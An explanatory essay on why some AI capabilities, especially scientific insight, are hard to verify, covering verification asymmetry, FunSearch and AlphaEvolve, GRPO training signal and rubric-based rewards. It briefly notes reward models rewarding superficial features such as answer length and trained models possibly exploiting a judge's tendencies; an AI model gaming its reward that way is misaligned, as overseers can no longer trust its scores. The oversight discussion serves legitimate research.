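# Hard-to-verify AI capabilities and the evaluation of AI-generated scientific insight

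## What makes an AI capability hard to verify?

An AI capability is hard to verify when nobody can tell quickly, cheaply and reliably whether the work it produces is good. Arithmetic and much computer programming are easy to verify because a calculator can confirm a sum and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Scientific insight is harder because it may take years to learn whether a new idea about a disease is right, and specialists who accept it may still disagree about whether it was important. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counted discoveries like the gene-editing technique CRISPR among the hard-to-verify tasks in an interview quoted in *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an essay by the investment firm Wing. The difficulty matters to AI developers because they improve their systems largely by having them try many things and keeping what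 passes a check.

### Models, verifiers and rewards

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability Q of a whole answer, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_L, as a product in which each factor depends on the prompt X and on the tokens already drawn:

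Q(y₁, …, y_L | X) = Q(y₁ | X) × Q(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × Q(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, X)

The same prompt can lead to many answers, and a probable answer may not be correct. Separating good answers from bad ones requires a verifier, which is any procedure for judging whether an output is good or how good it is. A verifier can be a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a laboratory assay, a human expert or another language model.

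In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and a verifier scores each one. The training process converts the score into a numerical reward and adjusts the model's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Verifiability* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compares this to practice, which he says requires a way to start a new attempt, the means to make many attempts, and an automatic process that rewards each one.

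### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for tasks that take much less work to check than to do. A Sudoku is slow to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, since the obvious way to check is to add the numbers again. For other tasks, checking an answer is harder than proposing one. Wei's example is the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to think of but would take years to test on a general population.

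Translation resembles the long addition. Yang (2026) points out in *LLM's Verification Problem* that to be sure a translated paragraph is right, a checker more or less has to translate it. Yang considers it circular to have a second language model do the checking, because when checking a task is almost as hard as doing it, it is unclear why anyone should trust the second model more than the first.

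Sometimes, however, the solver can make a result that was hard to find easy to check by supplying extra information, called a certificate. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of prime numbers, for which one kind of proof is the Pratt certificate. For the number 7, the certificate could consist of the number 3 and the prime factors of 6, which are 2 and 3. The checker first confirms that 3⁶, or 729, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The checker then divides the exponent 6 by each of its prime factors and tries the resulting powers, finding that 3³ leaves 6 and 3² leaves 2. Together, these results show that 3⁶ is the first power of 3 to leave 1, and a number n has a base that first leaves 1 at the power n − 1 only if n is prime. If n has hundreds of digits, finding the factors of n − 1 may take a huge computation, but the checker only has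 to compute some powers and repeat the procedure for the factors.

Wei also describes how doing some of the work in advance can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases removes the need to read a program line by line. But someone must already know the answer to write an answer key, so answer keys work for examinations but are of little use for open scientific questions. A certificate would still help with those questions if one existed.

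Even within one task, some claims are harder to check than others. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users push answers on them, measures this with logic puzzles. The difficulty of rejecting a claim such as "the Dane owns the dog" is roughly the smallest number of clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. One clue may be enough to rule out one wrong answer, while ruling out another in the same puzzle takes several clues in combination. A claim and its denial can also differ this much in how hard they are to check. Cook notes that finding a solution proves that one exists, whereas a failed search leaves open whether anyone looked hard enough. Similarly, running a program until it stops proves that it stops, but no amount of waiting can prove that a program will run forever.

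Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check in the way that training requires:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalability: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

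Sudoku has the first four properties but not the fifth, because a grid is either right or wrong. The diet example is slow to verify, and also noisy if the volunteers misreport what they eat. Wei uses these properties to derive a "verifier's law" about which tasks AI will learn. Karpathy's conditions largely overlap with Wei's, but Karpathy also requires that each attempt can start fresh. This condition matters outside computers because a patient who has taken a drug cannot return to their initial state as a program can.

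Jan Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on overseeing AI systems, that evaluation is generally easier than production, including in academic research. He compares it to shopping for a smartphone, where a buyer can choose a good one without being able to build it. Computer science lends this intuition support, since many problems in the class NP look very hard to solve but are easy to check. But NP is defined by ease of checking, so its members cannot show that checking is easy elsewhere. Smartphones are also easy to check, because their merits show up within days of use, unlike those of the bison diet. Leike may well be right about large parts of academic research, but showing this requires evidence about research itself.

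### Different difficulties under one name

How to make a task easier to verify depends on why it is hard to verify. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) distinguishes tasks that are hard to evaluate because the goal is unclear from those where the goal is clear but success is still hard to check. The second kind needs to be divided further, because different tasks within it need different remedies.

The simplest obstacle is cost. Yang imagines a model that has to extract one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Each answer is easy to check by opening the file and finding the table, but at two minutes a file, checking them all would take more than 33,000 hours. Money solves this problem, and checking a random sample of a few hundred files would give a fair estimate of the error rate for much less. Because a job like this is easy to verify but not cheap, it is useful that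 Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), on software engineering, includes both conditions in its category of "easy-and-cheap-to-verify" work.

Money helps less with delay. A trial of a diet's effects over ten years takes ten years, however many people enrol. Researchers can measure something sooner, such as blood pressure after a month, but that is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality they care about. They also use proxies when direct measurement is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative but may kill the patient, while a petri dish experiment is safe but may have little bearing on what happens in a human body.

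Even a quick and affordable check can give the wrong verdict. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, recommends that a checking program should be almost certain to catch errors and accept correct solutions, with no failures in hundreds of repeated runs. Human experts fall far short of this standard. *DeepFact* (2026) tested how well specialists with doctorate-level training could check claims in research reports written by AI. Its researchers altered genuine sentences to introduce errors that real models make, such as invented references, and hid these among the other claims. They marked the experts on the hidden claims, for which they knew the right verdicts, and found unassisted expert checking unreliable. The design is good, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

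Grading errors matter more when the work is long. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models can grade solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, counts a solution as correct only if every step is. If a grader judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it judges all the steps of a twenty-step solution correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

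Several graders can outvote random mistakes, but not mistakes that most of them share. Shared mistakes are central to the argument of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026). They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People easily recognise a picture of a bus, for example, though hardly anyone can define what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Leading physicists polled in 1880 would have given a confident but false answer. Experiment and new theory eventually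 corrected the mistake, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Carlsmith notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that people disagree about which existing work in the field is good. Such a dispute can have two sources. Some experts may be mistaken, in which case more evidence should bring them together. Or they may agree on every fact but weigh qualities such as rigour and ambition differently, and more evidence will not settle that.

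Other work is hard to verify because its standard of success is unclear. *Good Benchmarks* would reject the task "make this game more fun", and offers a rough test for spotting similar tasks. If two experts each write a checking program from the same complete task description, any solution that passes one program should also pass the other.

Majumdar gives this idea a mathematical form. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the right output Y before anyone reads the prompt X, and let I(X;Y) be the part of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. Their ratio, R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), is a ceiling on how reliable any model can be at the task. The shortfall has two parts:

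1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

Here δ_r stands for missing information that somebody could in principle supply, and δ_u for matters of taste or culture that have no fixed answer. Both are zero for a formal proof. A medical diagnosis has a positive δ_r, which more tests can reduce, while creative writing has a positive δ_u, which nothing can reduce. Majumdar also compares scores on published benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the leading models have similar scores, those scores are near the maximum. On most writing benchmarks, the leading models also have similar scores, but well below the maximum. This pattern fits the theory, though unreliable grading of the writing could also produce it.

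Majumdar calls tasks with no shortfall "fully verifiable", which can mislead because R* measures only whether the available information fixes the answer. It captures unclear standards but not the resources or time a check requires. The 900-digit addition has a perfect R* of 1, yet it is no easier to check than to do. The health effects of the bison diet presumably have a fixed answer too, once all the relevant facts are in, but they would still take years to establish.

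These labels may not be permanent. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) argues that when a task looks unverifiable today, this may reflect what current models are good at as much as the task itself.

### Four questions about a scientific insight

Calling something a scientific insight implies that it is true, new and important, and that it explains something. Each of these claims needs its own check. The checks can differ widely between cases such as a machine-checked proof, a protein designed to attach to a molecule involved in a disease, and a proposal that a laboratory spend five years trying to slow ageing by clearing worn-out cells from the body.

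**Is it true?** The proof is the easiest to check. Mathematicians can write it in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that confirms that every step follows from the rules. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend, because an error in a definition can make a deep theorem trivial, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. A laboratory can measure whether the protein binds its target, though the test costs money and the results are noisy because some proteins stick to almost anything. Testing whether the protein helps patients is slow and risky. Experiments can test the premise of the ageing proposal, but the proposal as a whole is not true or false. It also implies that five years on this idea would achieve more than five years on another, and no laboratory can repeat the same five years to compare them. If the project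 fails, the idea may have been wrong or the experiments may have been poor. Bowkis and colleagues therefore count deciding which research directions are worth pursuing among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

**Is it new?** Calling a result new means claiming that no earlier version exists, which raises all the difficulties Cook describes. Lean cannot check this for the theorem. The same theorem may appear in a forgotten paper under different terminology, and finding it requires a literature search, which can always miss something. The protein's novelty is easier to check, at least on the surface, because a computer can compare its sequence with databases of known ones. But a protein with a new sequence may bind in a familiar way, so biologists have to decide which kind of novelty they care about. Almost any research direction resembles some earlier one, so the ageing proposal's novelty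 is a matter of degree, on which experts can reasonably differ.

**Does it matter?** A proof checker can verify a theorem's proof but not its importance, which depends largely on what other mathematicians go on to do with it and may take decades to emerge. For the protein, researchers can at least measure whether patients do better on it than on existing treatments. A funder considering the ageing proposal mostly wants to know how important it is, and has to decide before there are any results. Whether the hypothesis is true is a poor guide to importance at that stage, because testing a false idea can still lead to important work. The aether did not exist, yet the attempt to detect the Earth's motion through it produced one of the most important experiments in physics.

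Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A funder who cannot judge the ageing proposal on its merits can still consider whether the applicant has a good record and is honestly trying to do good work. Carlsmith thinks this kind of evidence may be harder to get when the applicant is an AI system, which makes judging the proposal itself more important. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* is more hopeful about research on making AI systems more capable. It acknowledges that a research idea is hard to evaluate in isolation, but notes that a good idea in this field eventually leads to better benchmark scores.

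**Does it explain anything?** Even in mathematics, people can be certain of a result without understanding it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through a long list of cases, and some mathematicians who accepted the result still wanted to know why it was true. Similarly, an assay can establish that the protein binds without revealing which features are responsible. Finding out takes further experiments, such as altering the protein one piece at a time and measuring it again. There is no agreed scale for how much an explanation explains, so this question also has the unclear standards that *Good Benchmarks* tells task writers to avoid. The ageing proposal offers a possible explanation, that worn-out cells help to cause the body's decline. This could be illuminating, but it explains ageing only if it is true, and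 the funder has to wait for the experiments to find that out.

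## Why do search and training need cheap checks?

AI developers use checks in both search and training. In search, they use checks to pick the best of a model's attempts without changing the model. In training, they use the results of the checks to change the model so that its later attempts are better. Both need many checks because most attempts at a hard problem fail.

### Guess and check

FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, showed early on that search with a language model could produce new mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In the eight-dimensional version, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three points lie on a line if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different. The aim is to collect as many points as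 possible with no three on a line.

There are far too many possible collections to try them all, but a computer can easily check any one of them. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer only has to confirm, for each pair, that the third point is not in the collection. A collection of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, which takes moments to check.

FunSearch repeats four steps:

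1. Propose: a language model receives two earlier programs and writes a new one. Each program gives every point a priority, and a fixed routine adds points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line.
2. Score: a computer runs the new program and counts the points in the resulting collection.
3. Keep: the system discards programs that crash or run out of time and stores the others with their scores.
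4. Vary: the next prompt draws mainly on high-scoring programs, so that the model builds on what has worked.

On its own, this loop could fill up with variations on one mediocre program, so Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran several populations of programs side by side. Every four hours they wiped out the worse half of the populations and restarted each from the best program in a surviving one. The language model had no special training for the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas. That was good enough because the scoring removed the bad programs. Their results took about a million samples from the model and included a collection of 512 points, larger than any previously known collection of its kind.

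AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, runs a similar loop with stronger models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, where FunSearch changed 10 or 20, and that it needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous record among methods that extend to larger matrices was 49, which had stood for 56 years.

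Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. To get more out of each call to the language model, they asked it for programs that search for solutions. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and could test millions of candidates. On one of the easier problems, they beat the best published bound with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system built outside Google, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

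The user still has to write the scoring program, and small choices in it can matter a lot. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to find cylinders that all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues had more success with a score based on distances than with the obvious score, the number of touching cylinders. That number does not change when two cylinders move closer without touching, while the distance-based score improves with each small step in the right direction.

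They needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. But designing a check can take much longer, even when running it takes very little compute. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, the experts spent many months finding which constraints and scores would steer it towards valid solutions.

### How many attempts a success takes

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

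1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the cap set experiment, only 4 of 140 runs found a collection of 512 points, so the chance of success, p, was roughly 3 per cent per run. A researcher who ran the search once would probably have missed the result. An even chance of finding it would require 24 runs, and a 95 per cent chance would require 104.

Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise a success. A researcher who can count the points in each collection can keep the largest one. This procedure is called best-of-n, which means making n attempts and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. If the researcher can't tell the attempts apart, they have to pick one at random, and their chance of picking a success stays at p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, no matter how many attempts they make.

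The price of a check limits n. With $1 million, a developer can buy a billion checks at a tenth of a cent each or 100 laboratory tests at $10,000 each.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected successes in a billion cheap checks | Chance of any success in 100 laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 million | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10 million | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 9.5% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.01% |

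At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, the developer with cheap checks has more successes than it could use, while the laboratory will probably have none. A search on the scale of FunSearch, with a million samples, would cost the laboratory $10 billion.

The table also shows that better attempts reduce the number of expensive checks needed. If a stronger model raises the success rate from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, 100 laboratory tests are almost certain to include a success. AlphaEvolve, for example, needs so many fewer samples that its users can spend around 100 hours of computing time evaluating each one. Its users can also run increasingly demanding tests in sequence, so that only promising candidates reach the expensive ones. A laboratory can do the same if it has a cheap test that predicts the result of the expensive one. Even so, Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments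 outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

### Learning from checked answers

Training aims to make the model better at a whole class of problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing a final answer with an answer key or running a program's tests. Many developers use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In RLVR it works as follows:

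1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. This gives each answer its "advantage".
4. The training process makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

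If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong answer about −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce.

GRPO compares each answer only with others to the same question, so it needs many answers per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. DeepSeek's first experiment used 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the questions would require about nine million graded answers. A trained model graded them. The training raised the score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

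Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much a group can teach. If k of the G answers in a group are right, the update consists of a direction, away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, multiplied by

√(k(G − k)) / G

For a group of eight answers, this factor is 0.5 when four are right, about 0.33 when one is right, and 0 when all or none are right. Bay and Yearick call a group with a factor of zero "silent". If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is silent is p^G + (1 − p)^G.

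If the model gets a question right 0.1 per cent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8 per cent, chance of containing a right one. In 1,000 such groups, the model would write 8,000 answers and learn from only about eight groups. Increasing the group size to 64 would raise the share of useful groups to about 6 per cent. If the model is right half the time, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight are useful. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a training method that varies with question difficulty, calculates that at least 83.2 per cent of groups give a signal when the success rate is between 20 and 80 per cent.

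Silent groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the small model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44 per cent of the problems would yield no signal, and with groups of 64, 17 per cent still would. Both easy and hard problems contribute, since the model solved 7.2 per cent of the problems on every attempt and failed 4 per cent on every attempt.

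*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which a model produced no right answers at successive points in training. This share correlated with the model's relative performance at −0.86. The result fits the theory, but weaker models fail more problems anyway, so it does not show that these failures held the model back.

Developers can reduce this waste in several ways, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys some of them. The training method DAPO replaces silent groups with new samples, but in a simulation by Bay and Yearick this took 3.5 times as much sampling. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead compares each reward with a fixed threshold, so the model still learns to avoid the answers in a group that are all wrong. The paper proves that this raises the chance of success on average. But the effect is likely to be tiny when success is very rare, because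 a few wrong answers reveal little about what a right answer would look like.

### Delay, noise and credit

Novikov and colleagues note that slow evaluations limit how many improvements AlphaEvolve can build on top of one another. Its search for faster matrix multiplication went through 15 successive changes to the program. If each change had needed a six-week laboratory experiment before the next could begin, the experiments would have taken 90 weeks.

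Delay causes another problem in training. A reward is most informative about the model that wrote the answer, but training on other tasks may have changed that model by the time a slow result arrives. Developers must either wait for the result or apply it to a model that might no longer write such an answer.

When checks are noisy, researchers have to repeat them. Suppose the typical random error in an assay is twice as large as the real difference between two proteins. To get the standard error of the measured difference down to half the real difference, a laboratory has to test each protein 32 times. Comparing two candidates would then use 64 of the 100 tests in the million-dollar budget. Errors that consistently favour bad work are worse, because training then reinforces that work.

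Even a fast and accurate check may give only one reward for a long piece of work. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage, so if a right answer contains a clever step and a pointless detour, training makes both more likely. This error can average out over many answers. If the detour is just as common in wrong answers, the pushes for and against it roughly cancel. But this takes more answers, and therefore more checks. A research project may involve hundreds of decisions and produce one result, and nobody can repeat it thousands of times to find out which decisions mattered.

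*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step of an answer, so a token gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. This narrows down which steps earned the reward, but it needs a verifier that can score unfinished answers.

### Learning as search over policies

In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim, a doctoral student at the South Korean university KAIST, argues that AlphaEvolve and RLVR are both forms of search. AlphaEvolve searches for a solution that passes a check, while RLVR searches for a policy (a way of turning problems into answers) that produces passing answers to a whole set of training problems. On this account, each update to the model's internal settings moves the search from one policy to another.

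AlphaEvolve only needs to find a good solution to the problem at hand, while a policy trained with RLVR has to work on new problems, for which the original check may not be available. Wei notes that fitting a method too closely to one problem, usually a fault in machine learning, is harmless in AlphaEvolve's case because solving that problem is the whole aim.

Kim calls the answer key to a competition problem "privileged information" because nobody knows how to produce it from the problem and a proposed solution alone. Developers can use the key during training, but the model will not have one when a user asks a new question.

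Privileged information can also improve the model's attempts. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) used a set of hard problems on which ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 per cent within 16 attempts. Its method gives the model the first part of a reference solution and has it finish the rest. The model succeeds more often when it receives more of the solution, so many problems that had produced only failures began to give a useful training signal. The method can't be applied to unsolved problems, because they have no reference solution.

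Kim contrasts privileged information with "auxiliary information", which someone can generate from the problem and the solution. Examples include a written derivation and a set of tests that a model writes from a description of what a program should do. Auxiliary information adds nothing new, but it can save the checker a lot of work, as a Pratt certificate does when checking that a number is prime. A model could use such information to build rough checks while working on a new problem, and then search for an answer that passes them.

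These rough checks matter because producing more answers is not enough. Bay and Yearick point out that the chance of having a right answer among the samples can keep rising after the ability to select it has stopped improving. For an open scientific question, the model has no answer key, so it must rely on such checks and whatever skills it learned on problems that had one.

### Testing verifier's law

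Wei's verifier's law is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei's explanation is that good checks let training take many steps with a lot of information in each, which agrees with the calculations for GRPO.

As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four of his five properties would struggle to become popular. Hard-to-verify tasks are therefore mostly missing from popular benchmarks, so results on those benchmarks are a poor test of whether AI does worse on such tasks.

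The claim of proportionality is too strong, because training depends on the model's success rate as well as on the check. With the same answer key, a group of eight answers gives a training signal more than 99 per cent of the time on one question and 0.8 per cent of the time on another, depending on how often the model is right.

Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, also seems less important than the other four. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score a partial proof. Yet Georgiev and colleagues used another Google system, AlphaProof, to write a complete proof that passed Lean's yes-or-no check. Wei notes that developers can get a graded reward by averaging right-or-wrong results over many problems.

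Georgiev and colleagues give a reason to doubt the second part. AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result on some of their 67 problems, although most of the problems came with a numerical score. They found it good at results that required a laborious search for the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insight. A defender of the law can reply that AI will solve those problems later, which is hard to refute because the law has no deadline. Wei also predicted in 2025 that, within a few years, AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties. This more specific prediction is easier to test.

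The law could also underestimate progress on tasks that are hard to verify. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where automatic grading is possible beyond mathematics and coding, and how much improvement in graded areas will spill over into other tasks. If the spillover is large, a model could become good at work that is hard to check. *DeepSeekMath* offers a little evidence of spillover. Training on English mathematics questions raised the model's score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark not used in training, from 84.6 to 88.8 per cent. But this is still mathematics with definite answers, so it is weak evidence of spillover to scientific judgement.

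*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify, which it compares to dividing birds into ravens and everything else. A comment on the post predicts that AI will automate tasks that are only expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. The budget calculation supports this prediction, because a cheaper test or a higher success rate can make an expensive task feasible, but neither would help if experts disagree about what counts as success.

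### When the attempts are the obstacle

An experiment published on the online forum LessWrong in 2026 suggested that a task may look unverifiable partly because of what current models can do. Its author asked 12 models, spanning three years of progress, to reproduce a published experiment on debate as a way of supervising AI. In the original experiment, a small neural network identifies a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two debaters take turns choosing which pixels the network receives, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. To reproduce the experiment correctly, a model has to train the network and program the debaters to plan their moves.

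The author listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts. GPT-3's code soon became nonsensical. GPT-3.5 could define the network but made basic mistakes in the rest of the program. OpenAI's later model o1 was the first to build a genuine version of the debate, in one of its three attempts. The programs from GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

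On a pass-or-fail test, the models would have seemed to make almost no progress before GPT-5, but the number of requirements they met improved from GPT-3.5 onwards. Steady improvement on individual requirements can look like a sudden jump when a pass requires meeting all of them. For example, a model that meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability 0.6 meets about eight on average, but meets all 14 in only 0.08 per cent of attempts. At a probability of 0.95, it meets all 14 in 49 per cent of attempts.

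The author also argues that in 2023 this task would have seemed unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so far from correct that a verifier could barely have distinguished better ones from worse ones. Once models began to write partly working programs, a verifier could rank them using the same 14 requirements. The author concludes that the obstacle had been the quality of the attempts, not the task.

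The argument fits GRPO, where an answer key is useless for training as long as every answer is wrong. But the evidence comes from 36 attempts at one favourable task. Its author could write the list of requirements because the original researchers had already published the experiment, and a program either meets such requirements or does not. A proposal for a new line of research has no such list, and we would not learn what to put on one just by getting better proposals.

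## Can a model be trained on work that has no reliable check?

Developers already train models to give medical advice, write fiction and hold conversations, although no program can mark such work right or wrong. They rely instead on judgements from people, a stronger model or the model being trained. What the model can learn depends on how good those judgements are.

The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score then becomes the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use rubrics instead, arguing that RLHF takes many comparisons and that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length.

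### Turning criteria into a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria, like the ones teachers use to mark essays. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how rubrics were first used to evaluate finished models and later to train new ones. Under its definition, graders should be able to check each criterion separately and reach the same verdict each time.

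The method of Gunjal and colleagues has four steps:

1. Write: a strong language model reads a question with a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria for that question. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. Answer: the model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Judge: a judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. Combine: a formula turns the verdicts into one reward per answer, and GRPO uses the rewards as it would use any others.

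The formula is a weighted average:

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The weight w_j is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If the only criterion is that the answer matches an answer key, the method is ordinary RLVR.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that met every other criterion but recommended 400 milliequivalents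 would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81, despite recommending more than twice the right dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than the fixed weights. The relative gain over training on the judge's mark without a rubric was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent evidence because that test has an answer key. On HealthBench, the same judge model marked the answers in training and in the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect what that judge tends to mark highly.

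A further experiment on HealthBench compared different sources of judgement:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, with no help | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

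Model-written criteria did about as well as the physicians', but only when the model had reference answers to work from. When the model wrote a rubric without them, the rubric was hardly better than showing the judge a reference answer. Much of the useful judgement therefore came from whoever wrote the reference answers, and open scientific questions don't have any.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses weaknesses of the weighted average. It sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, which would deal with the wrong dose. The method also uses a judge only where necessary. If a criterion concerns the time shown on a clock, for example, one model extracts the time stated in the answer, without seeing the correct time, and a program compares the two. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the trained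 model scored an average of 4.7 points above its starting point, but only 0.8 to 1.7 points above models trained by checking final answers alone.

A small set of expert grades can also be turned into a rubric for scoring many more answers. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a model to rewrite users' questions into better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a judge using these criteria agreed with expert grades it had not seen. The reward combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. Rewards differed within 44 per cent of groups of eight rewrites, compared with 6.5 per cent for a pass-or-fail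 reward, so the model could learn from many more groups. Search results improved by up to about 6 per cent. However, the automatic measure relied on questions with known answers, so the experiment is better evidence for graded rewards than for training without an answer key.

### Rewriting the question

Some questions are too vague for anyone to write a good rubric. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, give the example "explain machine learning", which has so many good answers that the criteria must be either incomplete or vague. They therefore change the question as well as the rubric.

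Making a question more specific can make it useless for training. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit in a 2018 medical guideline, and the rubric then required a figure that the model being trained could not look up. Four sampled answers each failed all six criteria, so the group gave no training signal.

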